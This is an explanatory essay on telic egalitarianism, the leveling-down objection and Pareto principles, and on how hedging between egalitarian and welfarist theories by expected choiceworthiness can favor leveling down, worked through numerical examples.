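# Leveling Down and Pareto Violations When Hedging Between Egalitarian and Welfarist Theories

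## Equality, welfare and uncertainty about which theory is right

Telic egalitarianism is the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Its main rivals in the ethics of distribution are utilitarianism, prioritarianism and sufficientarianism. These theories are welfarist, which here means that they count only people's welfare levels and never count a gain in welfare as making things worse. A telic egalitarian can count a gain that way, because a gain to someone already well off widens the gap between that person and everyone else. In leveling down, the better off lose their advantage and nobody benefits. Because this reduces inequality, a telic egalitarian must call it an improvement in that respect.

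Many people are unsure whether an egalitarian or a welfarist theory is true. They can hedge by weighting each theory by how probable they think it is, then choosing the outcome with the highest combined score. That outcome may be worse for some people than an alternative and better for nobody.

A small case makes this easier to follow. Two people, Ruth and Sam, will live with the result of a choice between three options. The numbers stand for lifetime welfare, Ruth's first:

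- Option A: (10, 4)
- Option B: (4, 4)
- Option C: (6, 6)

Each unit is an equally large benefit, no matter who receives it or how well off they already are. Neither Ruth nor Sam deserves more than the other or has a prior claim to anything. B levels A down because Ruth loses 6 units and Sam gains none. C is as equal as B, but moving from A to C takes 4 units from Ruth and gives Sam 2, so it is an ordinary trade-off between their interests.

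### Telic egalitarianism and the leveling-down objection

The term "telic" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* His Principle of Equality states that "It is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others." Taken alone, the principle gives no reason to prefer a world where everyone is equally well off to one where everyone is equally badly off. A pure egalitarian, who cares only about equality, would be indifferent between B and C. Most egalitarians therefore add a second principle, that it is in itself better if people are better off, and weigh the two against each other. Parfit calls them pluralist egalitarians.

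Parfit illustrates the weighing with three outcomes. In the first, everyone is at 150. In the second, half the people are at 199 and half at 200. In the third, half are at 101 and half at 200. The first is best for a pure egalitarian and worst for a utilitarian, since average welfare is slightly higher even in the third. Most pluralists would rank the first below the second, which combines a large gain in welfare with trivial inequality, and above the third, which combines large inequality with almost no gain in average welfare. For cases between these, Parfit sees no principled way to fix the relative weight of equality and welfare, so a pluralist can only say that a given weighting seems right.

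Inequality also has bad effects, such as envy, conflict and the power of some people over others, and a utilitarian can regret all of these. The telic claim is that inequality is bad even apart from its effects. Parfit isolates this claim by imagining a world whose two halves do not know of each other, as if nobody had yet crossed the Atlantic. Either half the people have a welfare level of 100 and half have 200, or everyone has 145. The inequality in the first state cannot affect relations between the halves, so anyone who thinks that state worse because of its inequality must think the inequality bad in itself.

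This leads to what Parfit named the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be "in one way a change for the better", however it comes about. Suppose a natural disaster reduces the better off to the level of everyone else and helps no one. A telic egalitarian must regard this as in one way better. The implication is harsher when the inequality is in natural endowments, because it would then be in one way better to blind the sighted even if this did nothing for the blind, which many people find impossible to believe.

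The objection depends on the phrase "in one way," since an outcome can be better in one respect and worse overall. Pluralist egalitarians can agree that blinding the sighted would be wrong and that its result would be far worse overall, because the loss of welfare outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit grants this, so a critic of egalitarianism must make the stronger claim that nothing about the result is good. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that egalitarians can resist that claim.

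Egalitarians disagree about whether leveling down can make an outcome better overall, and for someone who hedges, the overall verdict matters more than the verdict in one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) distinguishes strong from moderate pluralists. Strong pluralists think leveling down sometimes makes an outcome better on balance, while moderate pluralists think it makes the outcome better in one respect but never on balance. So every telic egalitarian thinks B is better than A in one respect, but only a pure egalitarian or a strong pluralist could prefer B to A overall.

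Two other views are also called egalitarianism. Deontic egalitarians, in Parfit's classification, believe we should aim for equality for a moral reason other than making the outcome better, such as justice or fair treatment. Relational egalitarians think equality depends on how people stand to one another in power, status and consideration, not on how much each person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes their aim as a community without social hierarchy, exploitation or marginalization. From here on, "egalitarian" without an adjective means the telic view.

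### Three theories that count only welfare

Write w₁ for the first person's welfare in an outcome, w₂ for the second person's, and so on. Utilitarians hold that an outcome is better the greater its total welfare:

U = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The totals are 14 for A, 8 for B and 12 for C, so a utilitarian ranks A first and B last.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. They pass each person's welfare through a function g before adding:

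P = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function g always rises, so every gain counts for something, but it rises more and more slowly, so the same gain counts for less the better off a person already is. Prioritarianism is therefore concerned with absolute levels of welfare, which Parfit compares to altitude: people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Each choice of g gives a different version of prioritarianism, and these versions can rank A and C differently. If g is the square root, A scores about 5.16 and C about 4.90, so A ranks first. If g(w) = −1/w, which gives more priority to the worse off, A scores −0.35 and C about −0.33, so C ranks first. B ranks last under both functions.

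Sufficientarians hold that what matters first is whether people have enough. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates in its entry on prioritarianism, there is a threshold t, and the comparison has two stages:

S₁ = g(min(w₁, t)) + … + g(min(wₙ, t)), and in case of a tie, S₂ = max(w₁, t) + … + max(wₙ, t)

The first sum excludes all welfare above the threshold t, and the second, which only breaks ties in the first, excludes all differences below it. If t is 5, Sam falls short in A and nobody falls short in C, so C is best, then A, then B. If t is 4, everyone has enough in all three options, so the first sum is tied and the ranking is the utilitarian one. The ranking therefore depends heavily on t, and *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) finds the existing literature "almost silent" on how to select it.

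All these theories rank A above B. The sufficientarian rule does so only because of its second stage. With t at 4, all six of Ruth's extra units lie above the threshold, so the first stage alone would rank A and B as equally good.

Egalitarians and prioritarians are easier to tell apart by their definitions than by their formulas. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a theorem that for any prioritarian ranking, there is a measure of inequality such that total welfare minus measured inequality gives the same ranking. An egalitarian who used that measure would agree with the prioritarian about every pair of outcomes, though for a different reason, and would never prefer B to A. So someone can believe that inequality is bad in itself without believing that leveling down is ever better on balance. Whether they believe both depends on how they measure inequality and how much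 weight they give it.

### The strong and weak Pareto principles

Two principles, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, express the thought that nothing can be better if it is better for no one.

According to the strong Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. For example, if Ruth is better off in A than in B and Sam is equally well off in both, the principle implies that A is better.

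The weak Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone. It implies that C is better than B, since both people have 6 in C and only 4 in B. It does not apply to A and B, because Sam does no better in A. Neither principle applies to A and C, because Ruth does better in A and Sam does better in C.

The strong principle implies the weak one, but not vice versa. An egalitarian who prefers B to A violates the strong principle but may still respect the weak one. A pure egalitarian violates the weak principle too, preferring (3, 3) to (10, 4) for the sake of equality even though (3, 3) is worse for both Sam and Ruth. A pure egalitarian is also indifferent between B and C, which violates the weak principle again because C is better for everyone and so must rank higher.

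### Moral uncertainty and expected choiceworthiness

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to the facts of the case. A person might know exactly what A, B and C would do to Ruth and Sam and still not know which to choose. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) represents such a person as having a credence in each of several moral theories, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that the theory is true. Each theory gives every option a level of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. For the telic theories above, choiceworthiness can be the goodness of the outcome.

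Where theories measure choiceworthiness on a common scale, MacAskill and colleagues argue that one should choose the option with the greatest expected choiceworthiness. To find it, multiply the choiceworthiness that each theory gives the option by one's credence in that theory, and add the results:

EC(x) = p₁ · CW₁(x) + p₂ · CW₂(x) + …

In one of their examples, a doctor named Susan has a single vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100. Giving each of them half would bring both to 49. Susan is sure that one should add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

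| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (credence 0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan knows that neither theory ranks splitting the drug first. Splitting it still has by far the highest expected choiceworthiness, because it comes close to the best on both theories, while each alternative risks a grave mistake on one of them. MacAskill and colleagues think she should split it. Their verdict shows that a combined ranking can put an option first even when none of the theories it combines does.

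Susan's arithmetic works because both theories value Anne's welfare on the same scale. Egalitarian and utilitarian scores may not share a scale, so adding them requires a way to convert one theory's units into the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats such comparisons as one of the field's central problems, and some philosophers think it insoluble. Others, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject hedging between moral theories altogether. They think that what a person ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, regardless of the person's doubts about them.

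### Agreement among people and agreement among theories

A hedger will want at least theory unanimity, the condition that if every theory in which one has credence ranks one option above another, the combined ranking should too. MacAskill and colleagues defend a somewhat stronger condition, dominance, which applies even if only some of the theories rank the option higher, provided the rest rank the two equally. In their example, Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks it most likely that animal welfare has no moral value, but she is not certain. Ordering the foie gras would be inappropriate because the risotto is better on one of her hypotheses and worse on none.

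Maximizing expected choiceworthiness satisfies theory unanimity. If every theory gives A a higher score than B, then each difference CW(A) − CW(B) is positive. Multiplying these differences by positive credences and adding them gives a positive total, so A has higher expected choiceworthiness than B.

Theory unanimity resembles the weak Pareto principle, with theories in place of people. The Pareto principles concern what is better for Ruth and for Sam, whereas theory unanimity concerns what is better according to utilitarianism, egalitarianism and other theories. Ruth and Sam have no conflict of interest over A and B, because neither is better off in B. The theories may well conflict, though, and theory unanimity requires nothing when they do. A strong pluralist egalitarian theory, for example, can rank B above A while the three welfarist theories rank A above B.

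Someone who is almost certain of such an egalitarian theory may still have a small credence in utilitarianism. For this person, the difference in favor of A is the sum of a large negative term from the egalitarian theory and a positive term from utilitarianism that shrinks with that credence. If the credence is low enough, the sum is negative and B ranks above A, even though choosing B over A is a pure loss for Ruth. The combined ranking still satisfies theory unanimity, because it follows the two theories wherever they agree, for instance in placing C above B.

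The safeguard works when every theory in the mixture satisfies the strong Pareto principle. Each theory then ranks A above B, so any rule that respects theory unanimity must do the same, whatever the credences and exchange rate. When each option's outcome is certain, a hedger who uses such a rule can favor leveling down only if at least one of the theories violates strong Pareto.

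## How much weight on equality makes leveling down better overall

Strong and moderate pluralists disagree about whether a gain in equality can ever outweigh the welfare lost in leveling down. Once an egalitarian writes their theory as a function, we can calculate whether it is strong or moderate.

### Writing the theory as a function

A purely egalitarian theory ranks B (4, 4) above A (10, 4) and gives Ruth's loss no weight. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, calls such theories monistic and cites two reasons for rejecting them. First, Temkin accepts that blinding everybody would be better in one respect but would not do it, because "Equality is not all that matters." Second, the philosopher Joseph Raz finds it implausible that equal shares of something could have value in themselves if the thing shared were neither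 good nor bad, so if equality of welfare matters, welfare must matter too.

A pluralist theory therefore needs a term for welfare and a term for inequality. The simplest version subtracts one from the other:

V = T − λD

T is total welfare, and D is the sum of the welfare gaps between all pairs of people, counting each pair once. The inequality weight λ is how much total welfare the egalitarian would give up to reduce D by one unit. The theory is utilitarian when λ is 0, and its rankings approach those of a pure egalitarian as λ grows.

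There is a formal case for combining the two terms by subtraction, though a pluralist doesn't have to. Ben Porath and Gilboa (1994), in *Linear measures, the gini index, and the income-equality trade-off*, start with a policymaker's preferences among income distributions that have the same total, then extend their axioms to distributions with different totals. If the policymaker ranks the same-total distributions by the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality based on the gaps between pairs of incomes, the extended ranking is given by a linear combination of total income and that index.

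For Ruth and Sam the function gives these scores:

| Option | Total welfare | Gap | V | V if λ = 0.5 | V if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 4) | 14 | 6 | 14 − 6λ | 11 | −4 |
| B (4, 4) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C (6, 6) | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If λ is below 1/3, A ranks first, as it does for a utilitarian. Between 1/3 and 1, C ranks first and B last. An egalitarian in this range would take 4 units from Ruth to give Sam 2, but would not take 6 from her without benefiting Sam. Above 1, the leveled outcome B ranks above A. At λ = 3, B is better than A by 12 points, and A ranks below even an outcome in which both people have zero welfare.

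### The threshold

The value 1 is specific to two people. Suppose there are n people, one of whom is better off than all the rest, and lower that person by one unit, leaving them at least as well off as anyone else. Total welfare falls by 1. The gap between this person and each of the other n − 1 people shrinks by 1, and no other gap changes. So

change in V = −1 + λ(n − 1)

which is positive exactly when λ is greater than 1/(n − 1). The threshold is 1 for two people, 1/2 for three and 1/9 for ten.

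Lowering several people at once takes a higher λ. Let the k best-off people each lose one unit and stay at least as well off as everyone else. The gaps among these k people do not change, but each of them is now one unit closer to each of the n − k others:

change in V = −k + λk(n − k)

This is positive when λ is greater than 1/(n − k). In a population of ten, lowering the top five is an improvement only if λ is above 1/5, and lowering the top nine only if λ is above 1. Lowering all ten by the same amount is never an improvement, because it closes no gaps.

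The single best-off person is the most exposed to leveling down, because lowering anyone else alone widens some gaps as well as narrowing others. When the second-best-off person loses a unit, the gaps to the n − 2 people below shrink and the gap to the person above grows, so the sum of the gaps falls by n − 3. Therefore, if λ is below 1/(n − 1), V rises whenever anyone gains and nobody loses, and the theory satisfies the strong Pareto principle.

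Above the threshold, the theory also violates the weak Pareto principle. Leveling down then raises V, and taking a small enough amount of welfare from everyone afterwards lowers V by less than that increase. The result is worse for every person than the original outcome but has a higher score. At λ = 3, for example, (3, 3) scores 6, which is 10 points more than A. With this function, an egalitarian can reject the strong principle and keep the weak one only when λ is exactly at the threshold, where leveling down the best-off person leaves V unchanged.

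### Why a growing population leaves equality so little weight

The threshold falls toward zero as n grows, and Gustafsson uses this fact to argue against pluralist egalitarians. The target is a measure that Temkin favors, which Gustafsson calls the Additive Individual-Complaints Measure. It adds up the absolute welfare differences between all distinct pairs of people, excluding any difference that is the worse-off person's own fault, and does not divide the sum by population size. Ruth and Sam are equally deserving, so in their case the measure equals D.

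Temkin's reason for adding is that "more of the bad is worse than less of the bad." He holds that undeserved disadvantage is worse when two people suffer it than when only one does, and that being below two people is worse than being below one.

Gustafsson imagines a population of n people, with one person at a welfare level of 2 and everyone else at 1, and then lowers the first person to 1. This removes one unit of welfare and n − 1 units of inequality, since each of the others was one unit below the top. Adding more people at level 1 increases the inequality without limit, while the loss of welfare stays at one unit. Anyone who thinks the leveled outcome is worse must believe that one unit of welfare outweighs n − 1 units of inequality, however large n is and however small the unit is. Gustafsson concludes that the importance of inequality relative to welfare has to be zero or arbitrarily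 close to it.

To rule out leveling down in populations of every size, λ must not exceed 1/(n − 1) for any n, and only λ = 0 meets that condition. Even if λ only has to rule out leveling down among up to a million people, it can be no more than about 0.000001. A then scores 13.999994 against 12 for C, and an egalitarian with that weight would agree with a utilitarian about nearly every choice affecting Ruth and Sam.

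Two proposed repairs fail to stop leveling down from being better overall. Temkin has suggested capping how much any one ideal, such as equality, can count against others. Gustafsson replies that leveling down would still be better overall if the capped badness of the inequality exceeded the value of one tiny gain, so the cap would have to be so low that inequality had almost no weight in large populations. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proposed a positive egalitarianism, in which pairs of equally well-off people make an outcome better and unequal pairs make it worse. This strengthens the case for leveling down, because the leveled outcome has n − 1 more equal pairs.

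The argument depends on holding λ fixed as the population grows. For a population of known size, an egalitarian can set λ just under the threshold and give equality a large role. With 1,000 people and λ = 1/1,000, an extra unit of welfare raises V by 1.999 if it goes to the worst-off person and by 0.001 if it goes to the best-off. An egalitarian could therefore avoid the argument's conclusion by lowering λ as n rises. But this requires a reason why a gap between two people should matter less when more people exist, and Temkin's case for adding complaints together does not include one.

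### Four commitments that conflict

Another argument in the literature concerns what people ought to do, and not only which outcomes are better. It holds that an egalitarian cannot consistently accept all of the following:

- Leveling down is impermissible.
- Standard pluralist egalitarian consequentialism is true: what one ought to do depends on how good the outcomes are, and both welfare and equality make outcomes better.
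- Inequality has more than trivial importance.
- The most plausible measures of how bad inequality is are correct.

When Ruth and Sam are the only people, no conflict has to arise. If D is the measure and λ is 0.5, equality has enough weight to move C ahead of A, but A still beats B by 11 to 8. A consequentialist with this theory would choose C, or A if only A and B were available.

If two more people are added at Sam's level, Ruth has 10 and three others have 4. Total welfare is 22 and the gaps add up to 18, which gives a score of 13. If Ruth drops to 4, the total is 16 with no gaps, so the score is 16. With the same weight on equality, the egalitarian now ought to level Ruth down. With one additional person instead of two, the outcomes would have tied at 12. The inconsistency therefore arises if the egalitarian sums the gaps and keeps a fixed weight across populations, but not in every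 choice.

An egalitarian can respond by accepting that leveling down is sometimes right, as strong pluralists do, or by reducing λ to nearly zero. They can also place egalitarianism within a nonconsequentialist moral theory, where the better outcome is not always the one we should bring about. The remaining response is to measure inequality differently.

### Dividing the gaps by the number of people

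Suppose the egalitarian divides the sum of the gaps by n before applying the weight:

V = T − λ(D/n)

Lowering the best-off person by one unit now reduces the inequality term by (n − 1)/n, so leveling down is an improvement when λ exceeds n/(n − 1). That threshold is 2 for two people and approaches 1 as the population grows. An egalitarian who keeps λ at 1 or below never favors leveling down, whatever the population size.

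*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* uses a function of this kind. The function counts every pair twice, so its weight α is half of λ. The paper keeps α below 1/2 because the Pareto principle would otherwise fail. Equality can still matter a great deal within that limit. In a large population with λ = 0.9, a unit of welfare for the worst-off person raises V about nineteen times as much as a unit for the best-off.

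A third option is the average gap per pair, which is D divided by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Lowering the best-off person by one unit reduces this average by 2/n, so the threshold is n/2. For each measure, the table shows the λ above which lowering the single best-off person counts as an improvement when the measure, weighted by λ, is subtracted from total welfare.

| Measure of inequality | 2 people | 10 people | 1,000 people |
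|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gaps | 1 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Sum of gaps divided by n | 2 | 1.11 | 1.001 |
| Average gap per pair | 1 | 5 | 500 |

The rising threshold in the last row has a drawback: with a fixed λ, inequality matters less and less as the population grows, because total welfare grows with the population and an average gap does not. Subtracting the average gap from average welfare instead fixes this and makes the threshold 1/2 at every population size.

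Dividing by n also keeps the theory's verdicts stable when a population is duplicated. With two copies of Ruth and Sam, two people have 10 and two have 4. The total doubles from 14 to 28, but the sum of the gaps quadruples from 6 to 24, because each Ruth is better off than both Sams. An egalitarian who uses summed gaps with λ = 0.7 would therefore leave a population of one pair alone but level down both Ruths in a population of two pairs. If the sum is divided by n, inequality doubles along with total welfare, so the verdict stays the same.

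Temkin raises a different worry about summed gaps, which he calls the Repellant Conclusion (reported by Gustafsson). On this measure, however extreme the inequality in one world, a large enough population with tiny gaps will have worse inequality. Two people who are 100 units apart have a summed gap of 100. A thousand people, half of them 0.01 units above the other half, have a summed gap of 2,500.

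Arrhenius and Mosquera, in *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered*, test the measures on a case in which better-off people join a population. The population starts with two people, at 10 and 20, and then 998 more join, all at 20. The sum of the gaps rises from 10 to 9,990, while the average gap per pair falls from 10 to 0.02. Arrhenius and Mosquera think many people would judge the larger population better in terms of equality, since it is very close to perfect equality. The philosopher Shlomi Segall disagrees, arguing that the inequality suffered by the one worse-off person has grown almost a thousandfold and that equality among the others does nothing to reduce it.

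Dividing by n gives an intermediate result here, with inequality rising from 5 to 9.99. An additive egalitarian will probably object that the measured badness only about doubles, even though the worse-off person is now below 999 people instead of one. Anyone who shares Segall's reaction has a reason to keep the plain sum, which also means keeping the vanishing threshold. If someone instead judges the larger population nearly equal, they can adopt an averaged measure, and Gustafsson agrees that such measures avoid the problem.

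### Welfare functions based on the Gini coefficient

Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is relative to the average. Writing μ for mean welfare or income, and taking each pair once,

G = D/(n²μ)

For A this is 6/(4 × 7), or about 0.21. Doubling everyone's welfare doubles every gap but leaves G unchanged, which appeals to people who think inequality is about shares. Those who think a gap of 12 is worse than a gap of 6 will prefer an absolute measure.

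The economist Amartya Sen proposed mean income × (1 − G) as a measure of social welfare. The mean cancels when the expression is multiplied out:

μ(1 − G) = μ − D/n²

Multiplying Sen's function by n gives T − D/n, so it ranks outcomes for a given population exactly as the previous function does with λ = 1, just under the threshold of n/(n − 1). A scores 5.5, B scores 4 and C scores 6, so leveling down makes things worse and the trade-off in Sam's favor makes them better. The best-off person's weight is always positive but small. In a population of ten, an extra unit of income raises the score by 0.01 if it goes to the richest person and by 0.19 if it goes to the poorest.

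Some other functions of the mean and the Gini coefficient (G) lack this property. *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity* (Amiel and Cowell 1997) derives a general test for whether a function always rises when someone's income rises and nobody's falls. In a large population, raising only the top income lowers 1 − G by almost the same percentage as it raises the mean. A function passes if a 1 percent rise in the mean more than makes up for a 1 percent fall in 1 − G. Sen's function is on the boundary of this condition, which is why its weight on the top person is positive in any finite population but shrinks as the population grows. The mean divided by 1 + G passes comfortably.

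The function μ(1 − G)/(1 + G), which John Chipman and Camilo Dagum each proposed, can rank leveling down as an improvement. Amiel and Cowell show this with three incomes of 4,500, 4,000 and 3,500. Raising the top income to 4,600 increases the mean from 4,000 to 4,033 and the Gini coefficient from 0.056 to 0.061, and the function's value drops from 3,579 to 3,572. Leveling the top income back down to 4,500 would therefore raise the function's value. Yet the same function puts A above B for Ruth and Sam, by about 4.5 to 4, so a single example is not enough to show that a measure never favors leveling down.

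Stark (2025), in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient into a Well-Behaved Social Welfare*, objects to the positive weight that Sen's function gives the top person, because any increase in the top income then raises the function, even though it can widen inequality considerably. Stark's alternative gives weight s to D/n and weight 1 − s to total income. A society can choose s to match how strongly its members feel about inequality. For two people, a rise in the top income lowers social welfare when s is above 2/3. Since λ = s/(1 − s), s = 2/3 corresponds to the threshold of λ = 2 in the table.

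Stark also offers a version that uses the logarithms of total income and of D/n, in which the threshold depends on the incomes. With incomes of 10 and 4, the threshold for s is 0.3, and it falls toward zero as the higher income approaches the lower one. The score also increases without limit as the gap closes, so for any positive s, lowering the richer person's income close enough to the poorer person's counts as an improvement.

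Stark's reason for penalizing top incomes is that people with lower incomes experience stress when they compare themselves with those above them. If so, a rise in the top income harms other people, so reversing it would benefit them and would not be leveling down. Ruth's and Sam's welfare levels already include any such stress, so it gives no reason to prefer B to A.

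## Calculating the credence at which the combined ranking favors leveling down

An egalitarian whose λ is above the threshold thinks that lowering the best-off person makes the outcome better overall. Someone who gives this theory a credence of only p may disagree, because the rest of their credence goes to a theory that counts only the lost welfare. Suppose the person takes two theories seriously, an egalitarian theory with score V and a welfarist theory with score W. The expected choiceworthiness of an option x is then

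EC(x) = p · k · V(x) + (1 − p) · W(x)

where k is the exchange rate that turns one unit of the egalitarian theory's value into units of the welfarist theory's value. Applying this formula to Ruth and Sam gives the credence at which B overtakes A. The thresholds that follow are calculations from the definitions, not findings from the literature.

### When no credence is high enough

Because expected choiceworthiness respects theory unanimity, a mixture never favors leveling down if every theory in it satisfies the strong Pareto principle. Someone who divides their credence among utilitarianism, prioritarianism and an egalitarian theory with λ = 0.5 will rank A above B whatever the credences and exchange rates.

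This guarantee assumes that the person uses the same credences to evaluate every option. Szabo and Modgil (2026) drop this assumption in *Accounting for Context*. In their main example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. The insulin's value depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot cannot predict well, so Szabo and Modgil lower the credence in utilitarianism for that option alone. They show that maximizing expected choiceworthiness can then violate theory unanimity, which they call the weak Pareto principle.

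The same could happen with Ruth and Sam. An egalitarian theory with λ = 0.5 gives A a score of 11 and (9, 4) a score of 10.5, while utilitarianism gives them 14 and 13. A person whose credence in the egalitarian theory was 0.9 when evaluating A but 0.5 when evaluating (9, 4) would score A at 11.3 and (9, 4) at 11.75. They would rank (9, 4) higher even though it is worse for Ruth, no better for Sam and worse on both theories. Szabo and Modgil regard such reversals as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data, and do not think they are necessarily undesirable. But they vary the credences because of features such as unpredictable consequences. The outcomes for Ruth and Sam are certain, so from here on p is the same for every option.

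### The threshold with a utilitarian partner

Let the welfarist theory be utilitarianism, so that W is total welfare T. Lowering the best-off of n people by one unit changes V by λ(n − 1) − 1 and changes T by −1. The combined score changes by

pk(λ(n − 1) − 1) − (1 − p)

which is positive exactly when

p > 1/(1 + k(λ(n − 1) − 1))

This holds only for λ above 1/(n − 1). At or below that value, the egalitarian theory does not favor the change either, so no credence in that theory makes the combined ranking favor leveling down.

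For two people, with λ = 3 and k = 1, the threshold is 1/3. The scores of the three options confirm this:

| Option | Egalitarian score | Utilitarian score | Combined, p = 0.2 | Combined, p = 1/3 | Combined, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 4) | −4 | 14 | 10.4 | 8 | 5 |
| B (4, 4) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C (6, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A and B tie when the credence in egalitarianism is 1/3, and B ranks higher when that credence is greater. A person can therefore think utilitarianism is more likely than egalitarianism, say 60 percent to 40 percent, and still favor leveling down.

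When k is 1, the formula simplifies to

EC = T − pλD

so the hedger ranks outcomes exactly as a pluralist egalitarian with an inequality weight of pλ would. Hedging against utilitarianism dilutes the concern for equality, and it can turn a strong pluralist into a moderate one. The earlier results about λ carry over with pλ in its place, including the result about the weak Pareto principle. At p = 0.5 the diluted weight is 1.5, and (3, 3) scores 6 against 5 for A, although both Ruth and Sam are worse off in it. For other exchange rates the diluted weight is pkλ/(1 − p + pk).

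Population size matters as much here as it did for λ. With λ held at 3 and k at 1, the credence needed falls from 1/3 for two people to 3.7 percent for ten and 0.3 percent for 101. If the egalitarian theory instead divides the sum of the gaps by n, the credence needed falls only from 2/3 for two people to about 1/3 in large populations.

A theory that values only equality has V = −D. Lowering the best-off person raises V by n − 1, so the mixture favors it when

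p > 1/(1 + k(n − 1))

With k = 1, the threshold credence is 1/2 for two people and about 1 percent for 101. If the egalitarian theory divides the gaps by n, the threshold for 101 people is about 1/2.

For two people, the credence at which the combined ranking favors leveling down is thus higher for the purely egalitarian theory (1/2) than for the pluralist theory with λ = 3 (1/3). This looks backwards because k means different things in the two cases. For the pluralist theory, k = 1 means that a unit of welfare counts equally on the pluralist and welfarist theories, and λ makes a unit of inequality three times as important. The purely egalitarian theory has no λ, so k alone determines how much welfare a unit of inequality is worth, and k = 1 is only a placeholder.

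### Fixing the exchange rate by a shared value

The exchange rate matters because a weighted sum depends on the units each theory uses. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of two theories, one measured in "utils" and the other in "micro-utils". The second theory's numbers would be a million times larger for no moral reason, which would give it undue weight in the sum.

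In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney argues that some theories share a value that fixes the rate. In Tarsney's example, Clara is certain that pleasure is good in itself but unsure whether beauty is too, so she divides her credence between a theory that values only pleasure and one that values both. Since she doesn't doubt the value of pleasure, she can treat a unit of it as worth the same on either theory. The expected value of an option is then the pleasure it contains, plus the beauty it contains multiplied by her credence in the second theory.

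Utilitarianism and pluralist egalitarianism both value welfare. Raising Ruth and Sam by one unit each adds 2 to total welfare and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so it adds 2 to the score on both theories. If this equal rise is worth the same whichever theory is true, k is 1. The combined score T − pλD then has the same form as Clara's, with the badness of inequality in place of beauty.

Tarsney notes that Clara might believe that pleasure has objective value if the first theory is true, but that its value depends on what people happen to care about if the second is true. She would then have no obvious reason to treat a unit of pleasure as worth the same on both theories. Likewise, k = 1 suits a person who is unsure only whether inequality is bad, not why welfare is good.

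MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question against a skeptic. Tarsney holds that Clara should believe pleasure is worth the same on both theories unless she can explain the difference, but a skeptic denies that she needs any such belief. They also argue that two theories can rank all options the same way and still differ in how much is at stake. They call the higher-stakes theory an amplified version of the other. Someone who used to rate human welfare far above animal welfare and now thinks them equal may have decided that animals matter more than they had thought, or that humans matter less. In one of their examples, eating chicken scores −9,900 if animals matter more and −0.99 if humans matter less.

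An egalitarian theory can be ambiguous in the same way. With λ = 3, an extra unit for Sam raises V by 4 and an extra unit for Ruth lowers it by 2. A person might think that egalitarianism, if true, adds the badness of inequality to the ordinary value of welfare, which gives k = 1. Or they might think that a benefit to Sam is worth the same on both theories, and that the theories differ over the value of benefits to Ruth. Then k = 1/4, and the threshold doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people who cannot decide between amplified versions of a theory should spread their credence over them. If the two values of k are equally likely, their average is 0.625 and the threshold is about 0.44.

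A purely egalitarian theory does not value welfare, so it has nothing in common with utilitarianism that could fix k. Tarsney allows a third theory to link the two. If the person also has a little credence in the pluralist theory with λ = 3, they can use its exchange rate, on which a unit of inequality is as bad as the loss of three units of welfare. That makes k equal to 3 for the purely egalitarian theory and lowers its threshold for two people from 1/2 to roughly 1/4. This works only if all the pluralist theories the person finds plausible have the same exchange rate, and they probably do not, given Parfit's view that no principle fixes the relative weight of equality and welfare.

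### Fixing it by equalizing variance

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, proposes rescaling the theories so that their scores have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean), which doesn't require finding a common value. The aim is to give equally probable theories "equal say", meaning equal influence on decisions. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence. If we treat a theory's scores as coordinates, its ordinary geometric distance from the nearest such indifferent theory depends only on the standard deviation of its scores, which is the square root of the variance. Equalizing variance therefore puts every theory at the same distance from having no influence.

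On this approach, k is the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores divided by that of the egalitarian scores. Suppose A and B are the only options and λ is 3. The egalitarian scores are −4 and 8, with a standard deviation of 6, and the utilitarian scores are 14 and 8, with a standard deviation of 3. So k is 1/2, and the threshold is 1/(1 + ½ × 2) = 1/2.

With only two options, the threshold is 1/2 for every λ above 1. If λ is 1.01, B is better than A by only 0.06 on the egalitarian theory, but equalizing variance gives that difference the same weight as the 6 units that separate A and B on the utilitarian theory. The combined ranking therefore follows whichever theory is more probable, regardless of how much is at stake on each.

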